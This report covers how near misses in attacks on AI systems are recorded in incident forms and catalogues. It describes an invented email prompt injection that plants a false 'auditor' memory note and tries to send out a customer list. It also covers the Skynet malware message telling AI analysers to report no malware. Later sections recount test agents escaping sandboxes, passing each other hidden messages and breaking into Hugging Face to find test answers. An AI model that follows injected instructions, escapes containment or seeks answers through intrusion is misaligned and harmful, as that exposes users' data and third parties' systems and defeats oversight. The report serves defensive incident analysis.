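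The list rests on expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested whether investigators who have all 17 elements reach better conclusions. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be compulsory. A company that rents its model may be unable to record the reasoning text, because developers such as Google protect it from copying. Even where the text is available, it may not explain why the model acted as it did.

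The list also includes the authentication tokens that the agent used. Copying live tokens into incident records would be unwise, given that the Amazon Q attack began with a token that a stranger's code could read. An identifier for each token would usually serve the same purpose.

For near misses, the main thing missing is a field for recording which defence stopped the attack. An investigator could find the rejected message among the tool responses, but would have to work out for herself why it was rejected.

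### Recording weaknesses and recording events

Two earlier proposals cover AI systems in general. One, *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024), lists 15 elements, including the affected model, the root cause, how an attacker could exploit the weakness, its severity and the recommended repairs.

The worked example is membership inference, an attack used to find out whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set. The attacker needs data similar to the training data and must be able to query the model repeatedly. The root cause is that the model returns a precise probability for every answer, so one of the repairs is to round the probabilities. An engineer could act on this, but the example gives the model's version only as "2017", which would not help anyone find the same model.

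That form describes a weakness, so it has no place for what a particular attacker did or what stopped the attack. Bieringer and colleagues solve this with two linked records, one for the weakness and one for the event. One weakness can lead to many events, and an event can depend on several weaknesses. The mail company might have one record for the filter's blind spot, another for the model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions, and a dozen near-miss records linked to both.

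Bieringer and colleagues designed an event record that suits near misses well. It has fields for who had access to what, which security measures were in place and whether the attacker circumvented them, any fail-safe measures, evidence of the attacker's intent, and whether other systems might be affected. They based the record on calls with twelve specialists in fields such as red teaming and AI governance. However, their definition of an AI security incident requires actual harm, so it would exclude the mail assistant's near miss even though the record's fields fit it.

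Three members of the team independently labelled five incidents to test whether different people fill in the form alike. Their average agreement on the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two people share divided by the number of different labels they use between them, was 0.71, or roughly five shared labels out of seven. That's encouraging, but the labellers had also helped to design the form, and people who hadn't would probably agree less.

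The human labellers disagreed most about the type of harm, and also about whether an incident could affect other systems. Both questions are probably harder to answer for near misses, where the harm is hypothetical. Agreement between ChatGPT and the human labellers was only about 0.55, so Bieringer and colleagues recommend language models only as an aid to people filling in the form.

Some of the specialists found the form bureaucratic and said it asked for information a reporter might not have or might not want to share. A company could reasonably leave most fields blank for a blocked email and fill them all in for an attack that only the last layer of defense stopped.

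### The security gap in the OECD's framework

The form with the most international backing contains little about attacks. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's list of 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, for governments and others to use when reporting AI incidents and hazards.

The way the OECD chose the criteria probably explains the gap. It collected 88 candidates from four sources: its own scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, its portal on product recalls, and its monitor of AI incidents in the news. It kept a criterion that appeared in at least three of the four, or that added an essential detail. None of the four was built mainly for computer security, so criteria about how an attack works were unlikely to appear in three of them.

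*When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's website, describes information that security teams need but the framework does not cover. Its example is a home security camera that people can evade by changing their appearance. To decide what to do, a security team needs to know how easily people can make the change, how widely the trick is known, how common the camera is, and whether other products share its components.

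Whether to publish a weakness depends partly on how widely it is known. If attackers already use it, a public warning helps the camera's owners and tells attackers little. Publishing would mostly help attackers if only two researchers know about the weakness and the manufacturer doesn't have a fix yet. A near miss helps with this decision because it shows that at least one attacker knows about the weakness.

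The critics had worked with Bieringer and others on a related paper, so their criticism is not independent support for that team's form. They concede that security questions would be a burden in reports of accidents, such as a robot injuring someone. They suggest either adding security fields that apply only to attacks or handling attacks separately. The first option fits the framework, since Perset and colleagues expect some users to need additional guidelines.

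ETSI, a European standards body, has turned the OECD's criteria into a data format. Under ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), the mail company could give its near miss the severity "hazard". It would also have to enter a type of harm, although no harm occurred. The attacker's access, the method and the defence that held would go into free text, where software can't easily count or compare them.

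ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) notes a basic split between the needs of safety and security, and names a third part of the series for security. According to Bieringer and colleagues, ETSI chose their form as the basis for its work on exchanging security information. ETSI's *TC SAI* committee page features the first two parts but not the third, so the security part may not be out yet.

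An international standard is also being developed, with a target date of October 2027. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 data elements that remains compatible with the OECD's framework. The draft's definition of an AI incident expressly includes near misses, which is an improvement, but its largest group of elements still describes harm. A company that uses the standard will probably need to attach a separate security record.

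The table compares the four forms. "No" means the form has no specific field for the information, although a reporter could often put it in a general description.

| Information | Fazelnia and colleagues | Bieringer and colleagues | ETSI, Part 2 | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Access an attacker would need | Yes | No | Agent's permissions only |
| Steps in order | Steps an attacker would need to take | No | Only steps to reproduce it | Yes |
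| Defence that held | No | Yes, among security measures | No | No |
| Repairs | Yes | No | Optional | No |
| Confidence in inferences | No | No | No | No |

### Logs that expire and runs that don't repeat

A team can fill in these fields only if the evidence still exists. The text that misled an agent may disappear as soon as the agent finishes its task, so Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store the agent's full input in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

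The EU AI Act is of limited help in deciding what to record. It requires logs to be kept for at least six months but doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Its logging duties are part of the rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest and may never cover an ordinary mail assistant.

Six months can also be too short. If an attacker plants a false note in the assistant's memory in January and uses it in September, a company that deletes logs after six months will have lost the record of the January write. It could keep records of memory writes for several years, because they take up far less space than full conversations. It should also suspend deletion of all related logs as soon as it suspects a near miss.

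Running the attack again can't replace missing logs, because an agent makes many partly random choices in a row. If an agent makes ten choices and has a 90 per cent chance of repeating each one, it will follow the same path only about 35 per cent of the time. Its memory, its tools and the web pages it reads may also have changed since the attack.

A record should include the saved trajectory, which is the evidence of what happened, and the results of any reruns, which show how often it would happen again. A few failed reruns don't show that the original event never happened. The record should also give the number of reruns and the version the team used.

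### Secrets in the evidence

The full trajectory of an attack on a mail assistant may contain customers' letters, carelessly sent passwords, and the company's confidential instructions to the model. Investigators want all of it, but data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Pustozerova and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied this conflict in depth.

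They suggest different versions for different readers, such as the public, people trying to reproduce the attack, and courts. For standard reports they prefer broad categories to written accounts, because a detailed account can identify the company. But the reason a defence held rarely fits a category. The mail company could keep the full account internally and publish only that an "outgoing content rule" stopped a "prompt injection by email". A confidential exchange like the one in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) might allow more detail to be shared.

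Replacing secrets with digital fingerprints helps only in some cases. The fingerprint of a long random token reveals practically nothing about the token, but a phone number's fingerprint protects it much less, because anyone can calculate the fingerprints of all possible phone numbers and look for a match.

### Attacks on the records

An attacker who knows how a company reports incidents can also attack the reports. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent might alter its own logs. To prevent this, the company can send the logs to a system where the agent can add entries but not change them. If each entry also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, later alterations can be detected. Neither measure helps if the agent writes a false entry in the first place, so tools such as the mail server should keep their own logs.

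Someone might also attack a company to make it publish information. For example, if the law requires a detailed public report after an incident, a competitor could cause an incident and read the report. This is a good reason for a company to decide in advance what it will store and what it will disclose.

Publishing only totals doesn't entirely solve the problem, because an attacker can submit false reports. Suppose a regulator publishes the number of incidents in a category only when there are at least five. A competitor who suspects that a particular company has had an incident submits four false reports in a narrow category. If the regulator then publishes a total of five, the competitor knows that the category contains exactly one other report.

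Finally, the record of a prompt injection contains the instructions from the malicious email. If the company uses an AI agent to summarise its incident records, the agent may follow them. The original text should stay in a separate file, and no agent that can send messages should read it.

### A completed record

This record describes the invented near miss at the mail company, with the false memory note added. The middle column contains only what the logs and saved files show.

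| Field | Observed | Inferred, with confidence and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Real attack on 14 May; not a scheduled test | Near miss (high: see outcome) |
| Target | Mail assistant 3.2, with the filter and sending rule both on | Version 3.1 has the same weakness (moderate: same model, but nobody has tested it) |
| Access | Email from an outside address; no login | Anyone who can email the company could repeat it (high) |
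| Goal | Hidden text asks for "customers.csv" to go to a second outside address | Theft of the customer list (high). Help from an insider who knew the file name (low: the name is easy to guess) |
| Steps | 09:12:04 email arrives. 09:12:05 filter passes it. 09:12:11 assistant reads it. 09:12:16 assistant saves the second address as "auditor". 09:12:19 assistant opens the list. 09:12:25 assistant tries to send it | The hidden text caused these actions (high: no user asked for them, and 62 of 100 reruns ended the same way) |
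| Defences passed | Filter gave a risk score of 0.31, below its limit of 0.50. Model followed the instructions | Filter missed the email because it resembled a routine audit request (moderate: blunter versions scored above 0.50) |
| Defence that held | Sending rule rejected an attachment to an unknown address | Rule would not have stopped the list in the message text (high: the red team got it out that way on a test copy) |
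| Outcome | Mail server shows no message to either address. Tool log shows no other outgoing action | The list did not leave the company (high: two separate logs agree) |
| Evidence | Original email, full trajectory, copies of memory before and after, both logs | Logs are complete (moderate: the assistant can't edit them, but their clocks differ by up to two seconds) |
| Repairs | 14 May: team deletes the "auditor" note. 15 May: rule also checks message text. Model unchanged | New rule stops this kind of attack (moderate: it stopped all 40 test attacks, but the true failure rate could be about 7 per cent) |

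The company made its most urgent repair, extending the sending rule, because somebody asked why the rule had held. The reruns and the red team's test are demonstrations, so they appear only as support for inferences and don't count as further near misses.

Levels of confidence matter when the record suggests that the attacker may have learned the file name from inside the company. If the record stated this as fact, managers might start investigating their own staff. But if it left the idea out, nobody would think of it again when someone asked for a file with a much less obvious name in a second attack.

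## Which databases and taxonomies have room for near misses?

Most public catalogues of AI attacks and failures accept near misses, but few label them as such. Most have no field for an attack's outcome, so readers have to find it in the description. The main exceptions are the OECD's monitor, which can classify a near miss as a hazard, and VERIS, a general vocabulary for security incidents that includes "near miss" among its standard options.

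### What one entry stands for

The catalogues differ mainly in what they count, as the case of Tay shows. Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, in March 2016. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages, it began producing similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. MITRE records this in ATLAS as a case study of a poisoning attack. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of events involving AI, lists it as Incident 6. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, lists it as a vulnerability.

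CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, lists weaknesses only in particular products. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor records events reported in the news.

VERIS is a form for describing incidents and isn't specific to AI. One field records whether an event was a security incident, with the options confirmed, suspected, false positive and near miss. VERIS defines a near miss as an event in which the attacker's actions did not compromise anything the organisation owns. That is broader than this report's definition, because it doesn't require the attack to have got past a defence. But it does separate near misses from false alarms, which Ruohonen and colleagues treated as the same thing.

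| Catalogue | One entry is | How it gets in | Where a near miss shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | An attack technique, or a case study | MITRE adds it, sometimes from an outside submission | In the case study's description |
| AI Incident Database | An event | Somebody has to have reported it elsewhere | In the description |
| OECD monitor | An event | Software finds it in the news | In the category "hazard" |
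| AVID | A weakness | Contributors submit it | In the description, if at all |
| CVE | A weakness in a product | An authorised body, often the maker, gives it a number | In the description, if at all |
| VERIS | An event | The organisation fills in the form | In its own standard answer |

The Agent Incident Registry, a newer catalogue that Kumar and colleagues published in September 2026, covers only AI agents. Near misses should be fairly common there, since an agent takes many steps and a defence can stop it at any of them.

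The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies kinds of attack rather than individual events. Its categories cover the attacker's goal, capabilities (such as changing training data or sending queries) and knowledge of the model. The attack on the invented mail assistant aims at private data, works by controlling text that the model reads, and requires almost no knowledge of the model. This classification is the same whether or not the customer list leaves the company. The taxonomy has no category for outcomes, and none is necessary for classifying kinds of attack. But a company that builds its incident records from these categories needs to add a field for what happened.

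### How ATLAS describes an attack

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a joint project of MITRE and Microsoft. *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry by the training company CyberDefenders, says descriptions of attacks were then scattered across papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary. According to MITRE's release note *June 2021* (2021), the ATLAS website opened with 13 case studies and 47 techniques, counting sub-techniques. MITRE's July 2026 data has more than 50 case studies and 178 techniques, again counting sub-techniques.

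A tactic in ATLAS is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving that. The table matches the near miss at the mail company, including the false note in the assistant's memory, to ATLAS techniques. The last column gives each technique's maturity label.

| Step | Technique | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker emails hidden instructions to an inbox the assistant reads | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Demonstrated |
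| The model follows them | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated |
| The assistant saves the stranger's address as "auditor" | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Demonstrated |
| The assistant opens the customer list | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Demonstrated |
| The assistant tries to send the list out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized |

ATLAS has a name for every step, which is an advantage over the OECD's framework. An engineer at another company could search for these names and find similar attacks. But the list of steps would be the same if the customer list had reached the attacker. The only step marked "Realized" is the one that failed, because the label describes the technique's history rather than this attack.

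A company could get a near miss into ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now publishes updates monthly and has made it easier for outsiders to propose case studies.

### Incidents and exercises

MITRE gives each case study a type, either "Incident" or "Exercise". The other fields cover the actor, the target, the date and, for most incidents, who reported it, but none covers the outcome.

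Of the first 50 case studies in the July 2026 ATLAS data, 35 are exercises and 15 are incidents. The balance has hardly changed over time, with seven incidents among the first 25 entries and eight among the next 25. So ATLAS mostly contains demonstrations, which fits the finding that documented real attacks are scarce.

The descriptions of the 15 incidents show that the type covers very different things.

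| What the description shows | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker got something | 7 | Two people fooled a face recognition system at a Shanghai tax office and collected $77 million |
| The attack failed | 3 | The Amazon Q attack |
| The effect is unclear | 3 | Somebody flooded VirusTotal, a virus-sharing site, with altered copies of one piece of ransomware |
| The entry describes a tool for sale, not a particular attack | 1 | ProKYC, a program for faking identity checks |
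| The intruder was a researcher | 1 | A researcher got into the code repository of Clearview AI, a face recognition company |

An outcome field would have been especially useful in the VirusTotal case. The altered files got the same label as the original ransomware, but the entry doesn't record whether any security product learned something false from them, so the case could be a blocked attempt, a near miss or a breach.

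"Incident" and "exercise" don't match real attacks and tests very well either. MITRE classes the intrusion at Clearview as an incident, although a researcher carried it out. In another case, a researcher published a booby-trapped add-on for the AI assistant ClawdBot, and 16 strangers downloaded and ran it within eight hours. MITRE classes that as an exercise. The add-on only displayed a warning, but the people who ran it hadn't agreed to a test. In another exercise, a man got the secret key of MathGPT, a public website that answers maths questions, and also crashed the site. The type seems to depend on whether the intruder meant harm, though there are exceptions.

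### Three failed attacks in ATLAS

The best near-miss record among the first 50 case studies concerns fake websites that imitate well-known brands to steal passwords. A commercial detector screened web pages with several image classifiers, each checking for a different sign of fraud, and combined their results into one score. The attackers altered the brands' logos by hand. This fooled the copied-logo classifier, but the other classifiers still caught the pages.

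MITRE's description includes the defence that failed and the defences that held, although ATLAS has no fields for them. These attempts count as near misses if the company treats each classifier as a defence, and as blocked attempts if it treats the whole detector as one. The ATLAS entry dates from September 2025, almost three years after the attack in December 2022.

The next failure is a prototype of a malicious program called Skynet, which the security firm Check Point found in 2025. It contained a message telling any AI tool that analysed it to forget its instructions and report that it had detected no malware. Check Point tried the message on several models and it didn't work. The program was also unfinished: it gathered files but only printed their contents. ATLAS lists Skynet as an incident, but it would not count as a near miss here because there is no sign that it ever got past a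 defence on a real victim's system.

The last is the Amazon Q attack, which was a near miss for customers because the planted code contained a syntax error.

All three entries date from September 2025 or later, and none of the 32 earlier case studies clearly describes a failed real attack. Three entries are too few to establish a trend, but MITRE evidently has no rule against including failed attacks.

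### Can a failed attack make a technique "realized"?

As worded, the definitions of MITRE's maturity levels allow a technique to be rated Realized even if the attack that used it failed. *Updates* (2025), MITRE's notes on the release that introduced the levels, defines a technique as Feasible if researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated if a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system has shown that it is effective, and Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident. The lower two levels require the technique to have worked, but the top one requires only that a threat actor used it.

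In the July 2026 data, 18 techniques are Feasible (10 per cent), 92 are Demonstrated (52 per cent) and 68 are Realized (38 per cent). At least one of the 68 is probably labelled Realized because of a failed attack. The technique "Deploy AI Agent" covers attackers who start an AI agent on the victim's own machine, but in the Amazon Q attack, the likely basis for its label, the agent never started. MITRE added the technique on 28 January 2026, two days before the Amazon Q case study. The technique's description mentions giving the agent excessive permissions and switching off questions to the user, which is what the Amazon Q code was meant to do. No other incident among the first 50 case studies involves starting an agent like this.

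"Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion" is similar. It covers programs that check whether an analyst is watching them, and MITRE cites only one source for it, Check Point's report on Skynet.

There's a good argument for counting failures, because the label is supposed to help defenders set priorities. A technique that attackers are trying deserves attention even if the first attempt fails because of a typo. If the label changed only after a successful attack, someone would have to be harmed first.

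On the other hand, some attacks fail because the idea is bad. Skynet's message to AI tools didn't work on any model that Check Point tried, and a defender with limited time should probably worry more about a technique that red teams use successfully every week. A single scale can't show this difference because it combines who has tried a technique with whether it worked. MITRE could keep the three levels and add a mark for techniques whose only real uses failed, which would take little work if case studies had an outcome field.

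Labels can also be too low. Deepfake-assisted phishing, in which criminals imitate somebody's voice or face, is only Feasible in the July 2026 data. But MITRE cites real campaigns in its own description, including the theft of a reported $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, so by the definitions the label should be Realized. Indirect prompt injection is still labeled Demonstrated. If the mail company published its near miss, MITRE would have grounds to raise that label, even though the customer list never left the company.

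These errors matter more now that readers can filter ATLAS by maturity. Cunningham and Dotter present the filter as a way to separate emerging threats from mature ones. A team that filtered for only Realized techniques would currently miss deepfake-assisted phishing and indirect prompt injection.

In July 2026 MITRE added advice on red teams to ATLAS's list of mitigations. It recommends that they document unsuccessful attacks as well as successful ones, along with how each defence behaved. ATLAS's own records of failed attacks are less thorough than those a red team would have if it followed this advice.

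### Catalogues built from published reports

The AI Incident Database accepts failed attacks. MITRE cites two of the database's entries whose titles indicate failure, "LastPass CEO Voice Deepfake Attempt" and "Voice deepfake targets bank in failed transfer scam". In both cases, the attackers used AI to try to deceive people rather than attacking a machine learning system.

The AI Incident Database requires incidents to have a report from outside the database. According to a note in *Incident 1158*, its entry on the Amazon Q attack, the exception is "variants", which are repeats of a known incident with the same causes, harms and AI system. The mail company therefore couldn't enter its near miss as a new incident if the only account of it was in the company's own files. It could meet the requirement by publishing a statement, since AWS's own security bulletin is one of the four reports on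 the Amazon Q attack.

The database groups variants under the first reported incident, which keeps the list short but hides how often something happens. If forty companies caught the same malicious email at the same stage, the list would show one incident, with the other thirty-nine recorded as variants under it. For near misses, the repetition may be the most useful information, because it suggests that the attackers have found something worth trying again.

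The number of reports attached to an incident reflects press attention more than danger. The Amazon Q attack, which could have wiped customers' computers, has four reports, while Tay has 28 and an incident in which a video game's AI made the game unbalanced has 11. The AI Incident Database suggests the video game incident, Tay, and a conflict between Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bots as the three incidents similar to the Amazon Q attack. It bases these suggestions on the wording of the texts, so they are little help to somebody looking for other attacks that failed at the last step.

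The OECD's monitor depends on the press even more. Its software collects incidents and hazards from news sources and classifies them. Near misses fit in the hazard category, which also includes risks that nobody has tried to exploit. But a journalist has to write about a near miss before the software can find it, and any exaggeration in the article may end up in the entry. This happened in the monitor's summary of the Amazon Q attack, which describes nearly one million users as exposed.

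### What CVE leaves out

A CVE entry describes a flaw in a product so that users know what to fix, and it doesn't have to record how any attack went. A near miss can be listed only if it exposed such a flaw.

Weaknesses in AI products often don't qualify for a CVE number. Researchers at the security firm Lumia showed that an attacker with access to a computer's memory could steal login tokens from the desktop versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, then read the victim's conversations. According to MITRE, Microsoft replied that the attack didn't cross the kind of security boundary required for a CVE number. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational. These decisions are defensible, since someone who can read a computer's memory can already do a lot of harm. But they leave anyone documenting a near miss that used this attack without a CVE entry to cite.

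A disputed database entry can be nearly as unhelpful as no entry. Ray is a free program for running AI workloads on many computers at once, and one of its functions lets anyone who can reach it run commands without logging in. Its maintainer, Anyscale, fixed four other reported flaws but considers this one a design decision, because users are supposed to keep Ray on a protected network. The CVE entry is therefore marked as disputed, and automatic software scans don't show it, according to researchers at Oligo. Attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray systems for at least seven months when Oligo discovered the attacks.

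CVE can include weaknesses in models, though. In 2019 researchers built a copy of the model in Proofpoint's email filter and used it to write messages that the real filter let through. The weakness is listed as CVE-2019-20634. Copying the model was an attack on a model in the strict sense, and the remedy was for Proofpoint to reveal less about its scores. Where a weakness has no clear remedy, as when a language model sometimes follows strangers' instructions, it's hard to see what fix a CVE entry could offer users to install.

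### How severe was the Amazon Q flaw?

CVE entries usually include a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a copy of the Amazon Q entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists scores of 4.0 under CVSS version 3 and 5.1 under version 4.0, both of which count as medium.

The same judgement about the same flaw can produce different numbers under versions 3 and 4.0, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. Version 3 adds together one figure for how easy the flaw is to exploit and another for how much damage it does. Version 4.0 starts from combinations of ratings that experts have ranked by severity.

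The CVSS formula explains why a program meant to wipe computers scored so low. In version 3.1, an attack gets 2.52 for ease if it comes from within the computer, is easy to carry out, and needs neither an account nor any action by the user. Slight damage to just one of confidentiality, integrity and availability adds 1.41, for a total of 3.93, which CVSS rounds up to 4.0. Other ratings can also give 4.0, but this combination fits code that altered the product and did nothing more.

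If the attacker had typed the command correctly, the assistant would have deleted files and shut down servers, so the damage to both integrity and availability would have been high. The damage figure would rise to 5.18, and the total would rise by 3.7 points to 7.7, which counts as high.

Neither score measures how close the attack came. A score of 4.0 is right for someone deciding how urgently to remove version 1.84.0, because that version can't do much. But it's misleading for someone who wants to know how serious the event was, since a harmless bug that no attacker touched could get the same score. A score of 7.7 would show how serious the attack could have been but suggest that users were in danger. An incident record should give both scores and explain why they differ.

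The entry also covers only part of what went wrong. It describes the planted code as the flaw and lists version 1.85.0 as the fix, but it doesn't mention the token that let a stranger change the code. A reader who knew only the CVE entry might think AWS had shipped a slightly faulty program.

### One attack in three catalogues

The entries on the Amazon Q attack in ATLAS, CVE and the AI Incident Database agree on the basic facts but leave different impressions.

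| | ATLAS, case study AML.CS0047 | CVE-2025-8217 | AI Incident Database, Incident 1158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | What the attacker did | A faulty version of a product | An event that people reported |
| Date | 13 July 2025 | 30 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |
| Label | Incident | Medium severity | Users "harmed" |
| Why it failed | Syntax error | Syntax error | Not explained in the summary |

The dates refer to the malicious commit, the CVE entry and the release. Someone comparing lists by date could mistake them for three separate events.

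The AI Incident Database describes the parties to an incident in a standard sentence, in which one party allegedly developed and deployed an AI system "which harmed" another. The entry names users of Amazon Q and customers of AWS as the harmed party, although according to the entry's own description, the commands could have wiped files "if executed". This is probably because the standard sentence has a slot for people who were harmed and none for people who might have been. The editors could leave the slot empty and lose the information about who was at risk, or fill it and overstate what happened. A second slot, for parties that the event endangered, would solve this.

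A person or program that counts victims from that field without reading the description will therefore get the wrong number. This affects near misses most, because the field and the description conflict only when the harm didn't happen.

ATLAS is better on the outcome but worse on the timing. MITRE writes that Amazon identified the issue on 23 July and had published a clean version by 25 July. Those dates match AWS's bulletin, but AWS had begun removing the code on 18 July. Someone using ATLAS to study how fast companies find attacks would conclude that AWS took ten days, about twice as long as it did.

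The OECD's monitor also has an entry, so at least four databases cover the attack. ATLAS describes it most fully, so a company should probably read that entry first and then check the dates elsewhere.

### Duplicates

Several ATLAS case studies also appear in the AI Incident Database, including Tay, ProKYC and a scheme for selling access to stolen AI accounts. Adding totals from different catalogues can therefore count the same incident twice.

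The catalogues may disagree about whether something happened. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker could publish a malicious package under one of the invented names. MITRE classifies its case study of this attack as an exercise because security researchers carried it out. The AI Incident Database lists it as an incident, under a title about packages "with Potential Malware Downloaded Thousands of Times by Developers". Anyone merging the two lists would have to decide which description is right.

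Cross-references help only where editors have added them. The ATLAS entry on Tay cites both other catalogues, so a program could match all three. The ATLAS entry on Amazon Q cites the CVE number but not Incident 1158. That entry and Incident 1158 both link to AWS bulletin AWS-2025-015, so a program that compared sources would find the match. Catalogues could make matching much easier by asking for the number of the original announcement whenever there is one.

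A cautious method is to treat each attack as one event, list every catalogue entry for it, and record where the entries disagree. For the Amazon Q attack, this gives one near miss with four entries. Adding up the catalogues' entries instead would give at least two incidents and a vulnerability, and would not show that they were the same event or that the attack had failed.

### The failures nobody publishes

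Merging duplicates would correct the number of known events, but events missing from every catalogue cause a larger error. A breach often becomes public because customers notice it or somebody sells the stolen data. A near miss has no victims to complain, so it usually becomes public only if the company or the attacker discloses it.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that in one year 1,050 attacks get past at least one defence, and that 50 of these are breaches and 1,000 are near misses. If half the breaches and 1 per cent of the near misses reach the news, a catalogue built from news reports will contain 25 breaches and 10 near misses. A reader would conclude that 71 per cent of attacks that get past a defence succeed, when the true figure is under 5 per cent.

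Of the ten ATLAS incidents with a clear result, seven were successes and three were failures. This doesn't show that 70 per cent of real attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many failures went unpublished. Unpublished failures also make it hard to compare defences. If a filter turns most attacks into near misses, public catalogues will record almost none of them, but may list each of the few attacks that get past it.

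Reporters' choices about what to publish also affect which near misses appear. At least seven of the 15 ATLAS incidents name a security company as the reporter, and such companies mostly publish attacks that are new or that their products caught. The logo-altering websites met both criteria. A company would have little reason to publish an ordinary malicious email that a sending rule stopped for the hundredth time, although readers could learn more about the rule from a hundred such emails than from one clever attack.

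Better fields would therefore fix only part of the problem. An outcome field in ATLAS, or a field for endangered users in the AI Incident Database, would make the near misses already recorded there easier to find and harder to misread, but the rest are in companies' private logs.

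## Who reports near misses, and what discourages them?

Companies seldom report near misses to outsiders. The main laws require reports only after serious harm or in a few narrow cases, and the voluntary channels offer limited protection. The company that reports also bears the burden, while others get most of the benefit. A break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a detailed proposal for a common reporting system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

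### The Hugging Face intrusion

While OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the agents got out of their sandboxes, virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. The sandboxes could fetch software from Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's own network that did have internet access. The agents found ways to make Artifactory send requests for them, and they left each other messages in it. Some agents that couldn't solve their test tasks then looked for answers on other companies' systems, and on 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

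No person ordered the agents to target Hugging Face, but one agent's recorded reasoning reads "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". That makes the incident an attack in a way that Replit's accidental database deletion wasn't. It was also a breach, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

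There were warning signs weeks earlier. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity took Artifactory offline. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' messages to each other meant. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

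In May the agents had got past OpenAI's isolation but had not yet broken into anyone else's systems, so for outsiders this was something like a near miss. The people who saw it and the people who most needed to hear about it worked for the same company. An outside exchange can't fix this internal reporting problem, because a company can only pass on what it has recognised.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the break-in. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face informed it several weeks later. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. "Several weeks" can't be right, since the agents first obtained Hugging Face credentials only 11 days before that announcement.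 But Hugging Face did go public first, publishing its own notice on 16 July.

### What SAFE would require

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published the SAFE draft on 4 August 2026. According to the Linux Foundation, contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face wrote the first version.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a draft under which members would have to report when an AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. Members would also report "certain near misses". Under the draft, a mistaken belief that the target was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it".

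The deadlines below combine those in Axios's article with the 72-hour rule that Cybersecurity Dive reports.

| Time limit | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
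| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

The SAFE rules would have made little difference for the July breach. If OpenAI had been a member, and the deadlines had run from Monday 20 July, when its staff made the connection, its confidential report would have been due by 24 July and its public one by 19 August. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August.

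In the May events, the agents hadn't yet entered anyone else's system, so OpenAI would have had to report the events only if they were among the "certain near misses". The same is true of the invented mail company, because its customer list never left the company. The final version will therefore have to define that phrase much more tightly.

Another episode from July shows an advantage of the draft's approach. An agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud company, and searched it for test answers but found none. Although the agent failed to achieve its goal, a member would still have to report the attempt because the access was unauthorised, and nobody would need to decide how close it came to succeeding.

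### The review and the evidence

SAFE's reviews would cover the model, its safeguards, tools and monitoring, the people in charge, and outside suppliers. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) adds that reviewers would ask whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner had invalidated a control that others relied on.

The Hugging Face case shows why a broad review is useful. Investigators who looked only at the model would ask why the agents cheated on their test. If they also looked at the tools and the staff, they would find that a supposedly isolated sandbox was one step from the internet, and that what one team saw in May never reached the people who needed it in July. Any of the three reviews could have led to a repair that prevented the breach.

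For such cases, the draft suggests blocking outgoing connections by default, listing the targets an agent may access, having someone independent check the isolation, and stopping an agent automatically when its permissions are unclear. SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies could run directly.

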